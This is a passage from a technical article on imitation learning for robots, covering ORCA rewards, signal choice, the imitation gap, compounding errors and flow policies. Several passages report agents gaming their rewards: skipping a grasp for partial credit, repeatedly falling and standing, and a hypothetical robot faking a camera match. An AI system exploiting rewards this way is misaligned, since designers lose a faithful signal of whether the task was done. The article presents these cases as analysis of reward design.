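which is the coverage of everything before the last frame, multiplied by how well the robot matches the last frame *now*. A robot that reaches the table and wanders off stops earning the full reward.

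Here is the calculation for a recording of A, B, C, with a match probability of 1 in the right place and 0.1 anywhere else.

| Moment | Place | Coverage of A | Coverage of A, B | Match with C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | | | | **Total** | **1.11** |
| 1 | C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
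| 3 | A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| | | | | **Total** | **0.03** |

ORCA also separates the runs along the line of squares. The table below uses λ = 1. For the other methods, it gives total distances, before optimal transport divides them by the number of moments.

| Squares visited | Optimal transport cost | DTW cost | TemporalOT cost | ORCA reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (straight to the table) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.57 |
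| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 (backwards) | 5 | 16 | 21 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (stays at the kettle) | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (one square short) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.58 |

Only ORCA puts the robot that delivers the tea in first place by itself.

### Ten arm tasks and four poses

Huey and colleagues then trained robots on ten Meta-world tasks, with one video for each. They left the first fifth of each video at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. A robot's score is the number of timesteps at which the task is complete, divided by the same count for the demonstrator. A robot that finishes sooner than the demonstrator can therefore score above 1, and a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the attempts succeeded.

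They also had a simulated human figure, the Humanoid, move its arms into four different poses without falling over. Here the "video" was ten images interpolated between the starting and final poses. The score is the number of moments, out of 120, in which the figure stands with its arms close to the right position. Both sets of results average three training runs per task.

| Reward | Meta-world, altered speed | Meta-world, original speed | Humanoid |
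|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA after pretraining | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.55 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| DTW | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Threshold | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| RoboCLIP | failed on all tasks | 0.05 | 11.9 |

Threshold is a hand-written rule that moves on to the next frame of the video once the robot matches the current one closely enough. RoboCLIP compares whole videos and gives a single reward at the end.

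Huey and colleagues report that ORCA improves on the best frame-matching method by 4.5 times on Meta-world and 6.6 times on the Humanoid. Both figures are relative to TemporalOT, but ordinary optimal transport did better than TemporalOT on the Humanoid. The improvement over ordinary optimal transport there is about threefold, which is still large, and ORCA alone does even better.

The middle column is more surprising. Optimal transport ignores the order of frames, yet at the original speed it scored about as well as TemporalOT. One likely reason is that Huey and colleagues gave every method the three-frame averaging that Fu and colleagues had introduced with TemporalOT. Physical constraints may also help keep the steps in order, because an arm can't push a bottle with a stick it hasn't picked up. Changing the speed cut optimal transport's score from 0.47 to 0.04. The method requires the robot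 to spend an equal share of its time on every frame of the video, which is the wrong share when the video speeds up partway through.

In a further test on three tasks, Huey and colleagues inserted pauses into the videos or accelerated parts of them at random. ORCA still outperformed TemporalOT in both cases, but pauses reduced its performance more than accelerations did.

### When partial credit pays better

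ORCA alone did badly at the original speed because a robot can get partial credit for a step it skips. In the stick-pushing task, the arm starts close to the stick, so it already matches the grasping frames fairly well. The robot trained on ORCA alone went straight for the bottle without the stick and scored 0.

For example, suppose the starting position matches the grasp with probability 0.5 and an episode has 20 moments. A robot that skips the grasp reaches the final pose at moment 6 and earns 0.5 for each of the remaining 15 moments, for a total of 7.5. A robot that grasps the stick arrives at moment 15 and earns 1 for each of the remaining 6 moments, for a total of 6. Skipping the grasp therefore earns more unless the robot learns to grasp faster.

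Huey and colleagues' remedy is to use the TemporalOT reward for the first half of training, so that the robot starts by spending some time on every part of the video. This raised the stick-pushing score to 0.48. Pretraining helps only if TemporalOT makes some progress on the task, so an engineer with a single video has to find out whether it will help. On the Humanoid pose with both arms out, TemporalOT almost always failed, and pretraining on it cut ORCA's score from 72.7 to 8.5. On the door-opening task with altered speed, pretraining cut the score from 1.60 to 0.89.

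### Later tests

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested ORCA on ten Meta-world tasks, with eight training runs per task. ORCA sometimes beat an improved version of optimal transport, but its results varied a lot from task to task. TemporalOT had almost no success.

They blame two features of the ORCA formula. One is the product, which penalises long videos. If a robot matches every frame with probability 0.95, its coverage is 0.60 after 10 frames but only 0.006 after 100. The other, they say, is that a robot can skip frames without penalty. This slightly overstates the problem, since the run A, C, C in the kitchen earns 0.21 instead of 1.11, but the penalty can be small. On Meta-world, Huey and colleagues set λ to 1 and measured the angle between image embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network computes from each frame. With these choices, even an embedding at right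 angles to the correct one gets a match probability of 0.37.

Liu and colleagues' own method trains a network to predict the time from one frame of a demonstration to another, which is negative if the second frame comes earlier. The robot's reward at each step is the predicted progress since the last frame, so it doesn't have to keep pace with a recording. The method learned more stably than ORCA across the tasks. The comparison doesn't show which is better for a single misaligned video, because Liu and colleagues used 100 videos per task, varied the starting positions widely and added a reward for completing the task.

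In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) tested how complex the reward needs to be when the speeds do match. They trained robots on nine Meta-world tasks with two demonstrations each. Rewarding the robot for being close to *any* frame of the demonstration never worked, which is unsurprising because a robot that stays where it started always matches the first frame. Comparing the robot's frame *t* with the demonstration's frame *t*, with the rewards smoothed over time, succeeded 49% of the time on average. TemporalOT succeeded 50% of the time and optimal transport 44%. So TemporalOT performed only slightly better than the frame-by-frame comparison, even when the speeds matched, as it assumes they do. The study did not include ORCA.

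### Rewards that depend on history

The reward for standing at the table depends on whether the robot has already been to the kettle. Standard reinforcement learning assumes instead that the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action (*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, 2025). Ho and Ermon showed that an agent that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure earns the same return as the demonstrator, but their result covers only Markovian rewards.

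The usual solution is to add a memory to the state. A *reward machine*, as *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it, has a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them and a reward for each move. The tea task needs four memory states: nothing done, been to the cupboard, been to the cupboard and then the kettle, and finished. The robot's square and its memory state together determine the reward. Reward machines for bigger tasks are hard to write by hand. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows which recordings are sufficient to infer one, with examples in small grid worlds.

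ORCA's coverage values are a softer memory of the same kind. The previous moment's values and the current image are enough to compute the new values and the reward. But Huey and colleagues' policies receive the fraction of the episode that has passed instead of those values. This is a rough substitute, since two robots can both be at the table halfway through the episode when only one has filled the mug.

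A reward that tracks order is also unhelpful when order doesn't matter. If the person in the video put down the fork before the knife, a robot that starts with the knife earns less ORCA reward, even if it lays the table equally well. Dong and colleagues found a milder example in maze navigation, where the agent learned from a fixed collection of past runs instead of exploring. The nearest-frame reward, which had failed on every Meta-world task, scored slightly higher there than the three alternatives.

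### Seeing the block

No alignment method can correct a distance that doesn't capture the important part of the image. In one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to put a brown block into a hole in a brown table. It copied the arm's movement to the hole but left the block behind, because the image encoder barely captured the block. Huey and colleagues saw the same pattern in ORCA's failures, where the arm followed the general motion but didn't line the gripper up with the object.

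On the Humanoid, distances from off-the-shelf image encoders were so noisy that training failed no matter how the frames were matched. Huey and colleagues therefore had to train their own network on about 9,000 images to predict the figure's joint positions, and they added a separate reward for staying upright. All the Humanoid scores except RoboCLIP's depend on that network.

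## Which signal should the agent be rewarded for matching?

Any signal a designer chooses leaves something out. When Fu and colleagues' robot left its block behind, a reward for matching the block's position would have revealed the failure immediately, but it would have ignored how the arm moved.

| Signal | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | the commands the demonstrator gave | whether they have the same effect on another body |
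| Body states | posture and movement | forces, and everything outside the body |
| Object states and contacts | what the body touches and moves | style, and any object nobody tracked |
| Images and embeddings | what the camera sees and the encoder keeps | hidden or small details |
| Outcomes | whether the task got done | the method and its side effects |
| First-person video, gaze, muscle activity | what the person saw, looked at or exerted | whether the world changed in the same way |

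### Actions and body states

Copying a demonstrator's actions works only if the same command has the same effect for the agent. If a person steers the tea robot across a dry floor, the recorded wheel speeds may make it skid on a wet one. In *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Gangwani and Peng (2020) trained a simulated four-legged walker in normal gravity and found that its policy did badly at half gravity. They argue that a demonstrator's actions are of little use when the physics differ, because the same action leads to a different state.

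When the physics are the same, actions may add little. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a discriminator that received either states and actions or states alone, and found no benefit from including the actions. In a deterministic simulation where motors drive every joint, the action can be worked out from the states before and after it. Merel and colleagues argue that it can often be guessed reasonably well even when these conditions don't hold.

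Leaving out actions also lets an agent learn from a demonstrator with a different body. Merel and colleagues trained a three-segment arm to imitate a two-segment arm reaching for a moving target. Their discriminator received only the direction and distance from the hand to the target, which mean the same thing for both arms. The three-segment arm learned to reach, but someone had to know that this was the right quantity to match.

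Joint angles were a poor target for a humanoid learning to walk from less than 30 seconds of motion capture. Its arms jerked unnaturally, perhaps because small errors build up along the chain of joints from torso to hand. With a 60 cm arm, an error of 5 degrees at the shoulder moves the hand by about 5 cm. The gait improved greatly when Merel and colleagues switched the target to the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis, along with some measures of speed and balance. They judged the improvement from videos and changed the policy's inputs at the same time, so the new reward signal may not account for all of it.

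Matching body states can also reward repetition. Merel and colleagues trained a character to get up from the floor, using clips of people getting up and a small reward for having its head at standing height. In some training runs it learned to stand up, fall over and stand up again. Each repeat produces more movements like those in the clips, which probably explains why the discriminator didn't penalize it.

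State matching has a more basic problem when the agent can't physically reach the demonstrator's states. Adversarial imitation from states alone worked for Gangwani and Peng's walker in normal gravity but failed at half gravity. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) gives a likely reason. If the agent can't make the demonstrator's movements, a powerful discriminator can identify every step as the agent's, so good and bad attempts get similarly low rewards.

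Gangwani and Peng deal with this by keeping the agent's five runs whose states come closest to the demonstrator's, and replacing them as better runs appear during training. The agent imitates these runs, so it always copies something its own body has done. The method produced much better policies than earlier methods when the agent's physics differed from the demonstrator's. When the physics was the same, it did better on three simulated bodies and worse on a fourth.

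### Contacts and forces

A character can match the joint angles of sitting without actually sitting, by holding the pose just above a chair with its legs taking all the weight. *QuestEnvSim* (Lee, Starke and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a contact reward to a system that animates a virtual-reality user's avatar. The reward is higher when the same parts of the avatar's body (hands, feet, pelvis and spine) touch the scene as in the motion-capture recording.

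In a living-room test, removing the contact reward left the average headset error at 5.7 cm but reduced the share of runs that stayed on track for 30 seconds from 61% to 38%. The average error did not reflect the additional failures because the researchers stopped measuring it once a run had failed.

*ADP* (adversarial dynamics priors; Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops poses altogether. Its discriminator receives the motion of the robot's centre of mass, its angular momentum, the force on each foot and whether each foot is on the ground, over eight consecutive time steps. The researchers compared it with AMP, an earlier method whose discriminator uses joint angles, joint speeds and the positions of the hands and feet. Both methods learned from the same reference motions and also received a reward for walking as commanded. The researchers tested them with a sudden push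 that changed a simulated humanoid's speed by 3 metres per second.

| Reward added to the walking task | Runs without a fall |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Hand-built distance, dynamics features | 14.1% |
| Discriminator, poses (AMP) | 73.4% |
| Discriminator, dynamics features (ADP) | 91.4% |

A push changes momentum and foot forces immediately but affects the joint angles later. The disturbance rose to half its peak in 20 milliseconds in the dynamics features, compared with 160 milliseconds in joint angles and speeds. But the method in the second row uses the same features as ADP and does far worse than AMP, so a good signal also needs a good way to measure likeness.

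Contact timing, meaning when each foot was on the ground, mattered most. Without it, the success rate fell to 30.5%, compared with 45.3% without momentum and 82.0% without foot forces. But contact timing can also mislead, because the reference motions follow a fixed stepping schedule, while a robot that has just been pushed has to step when it needs to. A longer window gives the discriminator more chance to penalise that difference, and success fell to 33.6% when the discriminator saw sixteen time steps instead of eight.

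These results are weaker evidence about imitating people than they may appear from the table, because the reference motions came from an optimisation program with a simplified model of the robot. AMP might have done better with good recordings of human movement. The figures are also not fully consistent, since Lee, Lee and colleagues report that AMP survives pushes of 99 newton-seconds more than 80% of the time, while the table gives 73.4% for the same push. Because ADP doesn't score joint movements, nothing in it makes the robot move naturally.

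### Asking for a good outcome

An outcome reward does not depend on the method, so the character in Peng and colleagues' throwing task could run to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. Outcomes can also mislead a model that learns from recordings and is then asked for a good result.

Suppose one door always gives a reward of 3, while another gives 10 on one day in ten and nothing on the rest. Every recorded run with a reward of 10 used the second door, so a model asked to produce such a run picks that door every time and gets an average reward of 1. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, attribute this mistake to the model treating the request for 10 as evidence that the second door will give 10 that day.

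### Matching what a person experienced

First-person video, gaze and muscle activity can capture things that a pose does not. Gaze shows which object a person checked before reaching for it. Muscle activity can show how hard someone gripped a mug, though a light grip and a tight one may look the same on camera.

There is a general argument for caution about rewarding an agent for reproducing such records. A sensor reading depends on the state of the task, *s*, and on how the sensors and the scene are arranged, *k*. A reward that compares readings has the form

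$$r=-d\bigl(f(s,k),\ o^{D}\bigr)$$

where *f* gives the agent's reading and *o*<sup>D</sup> is the person's. Any combination of *s* and *k* that produces the same reading earns the same reward. If changing *k* is easier than finishing the task, reinforcement learning will favour changing *k*.

Suppose the person's video ends with a mug in the middle of the view and the table behind it. If the tea robot is rewarded for matching that image, it could hold the mug up to its camera with the table in the background, or put a photograph in front of the lens. If it is rewarded for matching the person's gaze, it could stare at the mug and never lift it. If it is rewarded for matching muscle activity, it could push against the counter with the same effort. A scale on the table would show in each case that the mug wasn't there, but then the designer would be rewarding an outcome again.

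QuestEnvSim gives a harmless example of how this could happen. Its avatar steps onto a box when this raises its head to the height of the user's headset, and it tilts a chair to follow the user more closely. This was the right behaviour because the users were doing the same things. But if the reward measured only headset height, stepping onto a box would work just as well for matching a taller user.

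The avatar's training reward compared its whole body with motion capture, which provides more guidance than a headset recording. Even so, when the policy received only the headset's position and rotation, the average hand error rose from 5.2 to 12.2 cm, while the headset error rose only from 5.7 to 6.1 cm. In one case, Lee, Starke and colleagues saw the avatar's arms hover over a sofa while the user's arms were resting on it.

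### What the demonstrator knew

A recording of what someone did may not contain what they knew. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and anyone can look through a window first to see which, but doing so reduces their reward by 0.1. The demonstrator already knows where the prize is, so they go straight to it and receive the full 1. The recordings show demonstrators choosing each door half the time and never going to the window.

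An agent that doesn't know where the prize is best imitates the demonstrators by picking a door at random, which earns 0.5 on average. Looking first would earn 0.9, but the imitation objective penalizes it because no demonstrator ever looked.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the informed teacher's policy and the imitator's policy the *imitation gap*. They prove that the best imitator averages the teacher's behaviour over all the states it can't tell apart:

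$$\pi^{\text{imitator}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\text{teacher}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\right]$$

Here *S* is the full state and *f*(*S*) is the part the imitator observes. More recordings don't help, because the formula already describes a perfect imitator.

Matching the average of the teacher's actions can be worse than doing nothing. In one of Weihs and colleagues' tasks, opening a door with a combination lock always gives a reward of 1. There are also three unlocked doors, one with a reward of 2 and two with a reward of −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door with the reward of 2. A perfect imitator therefore picks one of the three unlocked doors at random, gets an average reward of −0.67 and never tries the lock.

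Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested an agent that starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach a target corner that only its teacher can see. Behaviour cloning succeeded 24% of the time, about the same as guessing one of the four corners, although the agent had enough time to visit them all. In another task, the teacher could see all the squares around it, so it had no reason to turn. The agent saw only the three squares in front of it and had to turn to see the rest. Behaviour cloning succeeded 12% of the time, and asking the teacher for the right action wherever the agent went raised this only to 15%.

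When the students received the same information as the teacher, all the standard methods matched the teacher or came close. This is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

### Taking one's own guess as evidence

An agent with a memory may fail to recover from opening the wrong door, even though it could remember finding nothing there and try the other. In the recordings, a person opens the left door only when the prize is on the left. An agent that has learned this pattern may open the left door at random and then treat its own choice as evidence that the prize is there. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

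They demonstrate it with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best, and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an agent that doesn't know tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best started at 20%. If it counts its own choice as if the demonstrator had made it, the belief becomes

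$$\frac{0.6\times 0.25}{0.6\times 0.25+4\times 0.1\times 0.75}=\frac{1}{3}$$

So losing makes the agent *more* confident in machine 3. If the agent learns only from the result, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out of the calculation and its belief falls to 1 in 13, or about 8%.

In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulated runs, the deluded agent played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. The agent that learned only from results moved towards machine 1 in all three. They suggest that a chatbot can make the same mistake when it treats its own earlier statement as information about the world.

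Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act, continuing from whatever it did, and asking the demonstrator what they would have done at that point. This needs a demonstrator who is available during training. A recording can't replace one, because it doesn't show what would have happened after a different choice. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

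*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial answer. In its example, drivers slow down because a forecast warned them of invisible ice. An agent imitating them without the forecast might infer from its own speed that there is no ice. In the paper's method, the agent first explores to learn how the hidden fact affects what happens. It then estimates that fact for each recording and learns what the demonstrator does in each case. The demonstrator doesn't have to answer questions, but the agent needs access to the environment, and the hidden fact must stay the same throughout a run. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends this line of work to hidden facts that change over time and that the demonstrator only partly knows.

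None of this makes the agent go to the window. As Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge, an agent cured of self-delusion won't necessarily find out the hidden fact as fast as possible. It learns from a wrong guess, which is enough with slot machines but not if it can open only one door. (Causal confusion is a different problem, in which the agent can see everything it needs but relies on the wrong cue.)

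### Demonstrations that include the search

One way to get an agent to look is to have it stop imitating the teacher where imitation can't work. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, trains an extra policy purely by imitation, using only what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where this policy reproduces the teacher's action, and learns mainly from the task reward elsewhere. On the locked-door task, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1, while pure imitation earned −0.59 and pure reinforcement learning earned 0.

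The advantage was smaller on more realistic tasks. ADVISOR reached a given point in simulated homes 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning alone. When it had to find an object, it was ahead early in training but ended slightly behind, at 29.9% against 31.6%. ADVISOR also needs a task reward, and designers often use demonstrations to avoid having to specify one.

If the teacher is a trained policy, the designer can limit what the teacher knows. RAIL trains the teacher on a representation that keeps only what the teacher and student can both observe, so the teacher has to learn to search. Students trained this way succeeded every time on both the corner task and the turning task. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also solved both, but on a harder task with image inputs it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 98% for RAIL.

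An experimenter can't retrain a person like this, but can hide information from them. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti et al., 2025), people steered a robot arm to fit pegs into matching holes. Some saw the full camera images, while others saw images with the hole's shape masked out and had to feel their way in. In both cases, the robot trained on the full images. It learned from demonstrations with a square and a star, and was then tested on two new shapes.

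| What the demonstrators saw | Plus | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 17% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% |
| Moderate random noise | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy random noise | 21% | 54% |

The robot could see the hole throughout, so it had all the information the demonstrators had. Copying people who searched for the hole seems to have taught it a method that also worked on shapes it hadn't seen. Hiding too much from the demonstrators spoils this effect. Under heavy noise, they succeeded only 58% of the time.

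Language models can have the same trouble with demonstrations from a well-informed author. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model solve maths problems with and without seeing the solution. It used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about 9 times per answer with the solution, compared with about 180 times without. They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on answers written with the solution, but only to 51.0% after training on answers written without it.

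All of those answers were correct, but the informed teacher that wrote the first set had no need to check for mistakes. Its answers were also about a sixth as long as the others, so this comparison can't separate the effect of removing doubt from the effect of shortening the answers. An informed teacher doesn't always do harm, either. In chemistry, a related method shortened the answers and quickly improved the scores, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the narrower range of problems.

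## Why does an agent that copies actions accurately still go wrong?

An agent can fail even when it sees everything the demonstrator saw and predicts the demonstrator's actions well. Behaviour cloning shows this most clearly because it trains the agent only to predict those actions. It searches for the policy with the smallest average *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions.

| Loss | Penalty for one prediction | Typical actions |
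|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | 1 if the action is wrong, 0 if it is right | button presses |
| Log loss | minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action | button presses, words |
| Squared error | squared distance from the demonstrator's action | steering angles, joint positions |

Under log loss, a policy's penalty is 0.11 if it gave the right action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning of language models uses this loss.

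All three losses test the policy on observations from the demonstrator's runs. Once the agent is in control, its own actions determine what it observes next.

### One mistake in a hundred

Suppose the tea robot picks the person's action 99% of the time on squares the person visited, and a trip takes 100 steps. The robot loses 1 point for each step on which something is wrong. If a mistake affected only its own step, the robot would lose 1 point per trip on average. But a mistake can take the robot off the person's path and lead to more mistakes.

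Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε<sub>t</sub> be the chance of a mistake at step *t* on the demonstrator's path, and let ε be its average over all *T* steps. At worst, the first mistake ruins every step from there to the end, so

$$\text{extra cost}\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon$$

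With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 100 points, the most an agent can lose on one trip. An agent could lose that many by always getting only the first step wrong, since its average error rate would still be 1 in 100. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the agent loses fewer points on average, but still far more than 1.

| Steps in the trip | Cost if a mistake affects one step | Cost if the first mistake ruins the rest |
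|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

### Asking for corrections

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", trains the agent on the situations its own actions lead to. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) start by cloning the demonstrator. They let the cloned policy run, ask the demonstrator what they would have done at each point, add the answers to the data and train again. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the agent's mistakes lead to.

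Apart from a constant, the extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong step adds two points before the tea robot is back on the path, *u* is 2, and 100 steps with an error rate of 0.01 add 2 points. If a wrong step can smash the mug, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with *T*². The ε in this bound is also harder to keep small, because it includes errors in the awkward situations the agent creates as well as in those the demonstrator encounters.

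Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. With plain cloning, extra laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 training rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, while the one trained with DAgger learned to get free.

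DAgger needs a demonstrator who can answer questions during training and a safe place for the agent to make mistakes, which is hard to arrange for cars. As the turning task showed, corrections also don't make up for information that only the demonstrator has.

### When cloning has no such penalty

The *T*²ε bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many recordings an agent needs, and found that the square can disappear with log loss. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the agent chooses from |Π| candidate policies that include the demonstrator's own. With *n* recordings and probability at least 1 − δ,

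$$J(\text{demonstrator})-J(\text{agent})\ \le\ 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *J* is the expected return and *R* is the largest possible return. The number of steps doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the agent loses at most 8.5% of *R*, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, *R* itself grows with the length, so the loss grows in proportion to the length but not to its square.

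The proof uses the chance that the agent disagrees with the demonstrator at some point in a run, instead of the error rate at each step. Both are in the same place until they first disagree, so this chance is the same on the agent's runs as on the demonstrator's. The agent loses at most *R* times this chance, which training with log loss on enough whole recordings makes small. The older analysis guaranteed only a small error rate per step, so the bound for a whole run was that rate multiplied by the number of steps and by the reward lost in a ruined run.

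Both results are correct. An agent with an evenly spread error rate of 1% makes at least one mistake in 63% of its 100-step runs, and any of those mistakes could still be disastrous. Foster and colleagues showed that, under their conditions, enough recordings rule out such an agent.

If the policy has a separate rule for every step, however, log |Π| grows with the number of steps, and the gap can again grow with the square of that number. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the guaranteed gap shrinks only with the square root of *n*. If no candidate policy matches the demonstrator, errors can build up again. This may have happened in the racing game, where the controller set the steering to a weighted sum of pixel colours, a rule that is probably too simple to represent a human driver. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that an algorithm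 could in principle avoid the build-up in such cases, but computationally efficient algorithms can reduce it only so far.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walker and an Atari game, rescaling total rewards so that length alone couldn't change them. The agent's loss didn't grow significantly as the runs got longer. The demonstrator was a neural network, and the agent had the same network design, so the policies it could learn were sure to include the demonstrator's. Researchers can't ensure this when the demonstrator is human.

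### When tiny errors grow exponentially

Agents can match button presses exactly, but not steering angles. A car that is always a thousandth of a degree off disagrees with the demonstrator at every step, so counting disagreements is not a useful way to measure its error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore asked whether such small errors die out or grow.

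In a simplified version of their argument, a robot is a distance *x* off its line. If it does nothing, its next error will be 1.05*x*, either on the same side or on the opposite side. The recordings don't show which, because the demonstrator never left the line. If the robot corrects by *kx*, its next error is (1.05 + *k*)*x* in one case and (−1.05 + *k*)*x* in the other. Whatever *k* is, at least one of these is 1.05*x* or more in size, and in that case the error grows at least 130-fold in 100 steps.

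This robot drifts away even if left alone, so its growing error is perhaps no surprise. But Simchowitz and colleagues found the same growth in stable systems, where disturbances die out both when the agent does nothing and when the demonstrator is in control. An agent that did nothing would be safe in such a system, but it wouldn't be imitating the demonstrator. The recordings fit two different systems, and a smooth policy that copies them must amplify errors in at least one. The error then grows at least as fast as 1.05<sup>*H*</sup> over *H* steps, until it reaches a ceiling.

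This result covers *simple* policies, which react smoothly to the present state and have the same randomness in every state. If the system is unstable, the error can grow as fast as 2<sup>*H*</sup> for any method that learns only from recordings. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, though. Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions, and its performance didn't get worse in longer runs.

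More varied recordings can prevent the error from growing exponentially. If small random disturbances spread the demonstrator's runs over neighbouring states, and the demonstrator recovers, the recordings show how to correct errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain cloning then grows at most in proportion to the task's length.

Another remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them out without observing the system in between. On one of the difficult stable systems, plain cloning controlled the system less well as training went on, even though its prediction error on held-out recordings kept falling. Chunking avoided the exponential growth in error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in stable systems, sufficiently long chunks limit how much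 error builds up, however long the task is.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting actions from past states reduces the build-up of errors. Chunking policies do this, and so do delayed policies, which decide at every step but base each action on an observation from several steps earlier. In the paper's tests, delayed policies perform about as well as chunking. This means that making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunking helps, although a policy with chunks of eight does make an eighth as many decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong.

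### Driving into the tree

A policy can also go wrong at the very first step if demonstrators disagree, as they did at the puddle. Suppose half of them pass a tree 1 m to the left and half pass it 1 m to the right. For a policy that passes at position *x*, with the tree at 0, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12(x+1)^2=x^2+1$$

Suppose half the demonstrators pass 1 m to the left of a tree and half pass 1 m to the right. An agent trained to minimize squared error learns to hit the tree, because steering straight at it gives an average squared error of 1, while passing on either side as a real demonstrator would gives 2. Switching to absolute error doesn't help, because every position from 1 m left to 1 m right has the same average error of 1, including the tree's.

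One response is to learn the whole distribution of actions and sample an action from it. With two buttons, "left" and "right", training with log loss does this by teaching the agent to give each a probability of one half. For continuous actions, many robotics researchers use *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into an action in several small steps, much as image generators turn noise into a picture.

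*Flow policies* are closely related. In training, the network receives a mixture *ta* + (1 − *t*)*z* of a demonstrated action *a* and random noise *z*, with *t* between 0 and 1. It learns to predict *a* − *z*, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions. At the tree, a perfectly trained flow policy passes on the right if the noise is positive and on the left if it is negative, so it goes each way half the time and never straight ahead.

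### Do robots need both ways round?

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) disputes a common explanation for the success of diffusion and flow policies in robotics, which is that they can represent several alternative actions. On 28 robot-learning benchmarks, the paper compares flow policies with policies trained by squared error, using the same network designs for both. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. Earlier comparisons had often also given the newer method a better network.

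Pan and colleagues then looked for evidence that the policies had learned alternative actions. If a policy had learned two ways round a tree, averaging its actions would send it into the trunk. Starting from zero noise would do the same, because zero lies exactly between the two sides. They tried both averaging and zero noise on three tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, doing kitchen chores in any order and fitting a tool precisely into place.

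| Success rate of flow policy | Random noise | Zero noise | Average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block | 97% | 97% | 95% |
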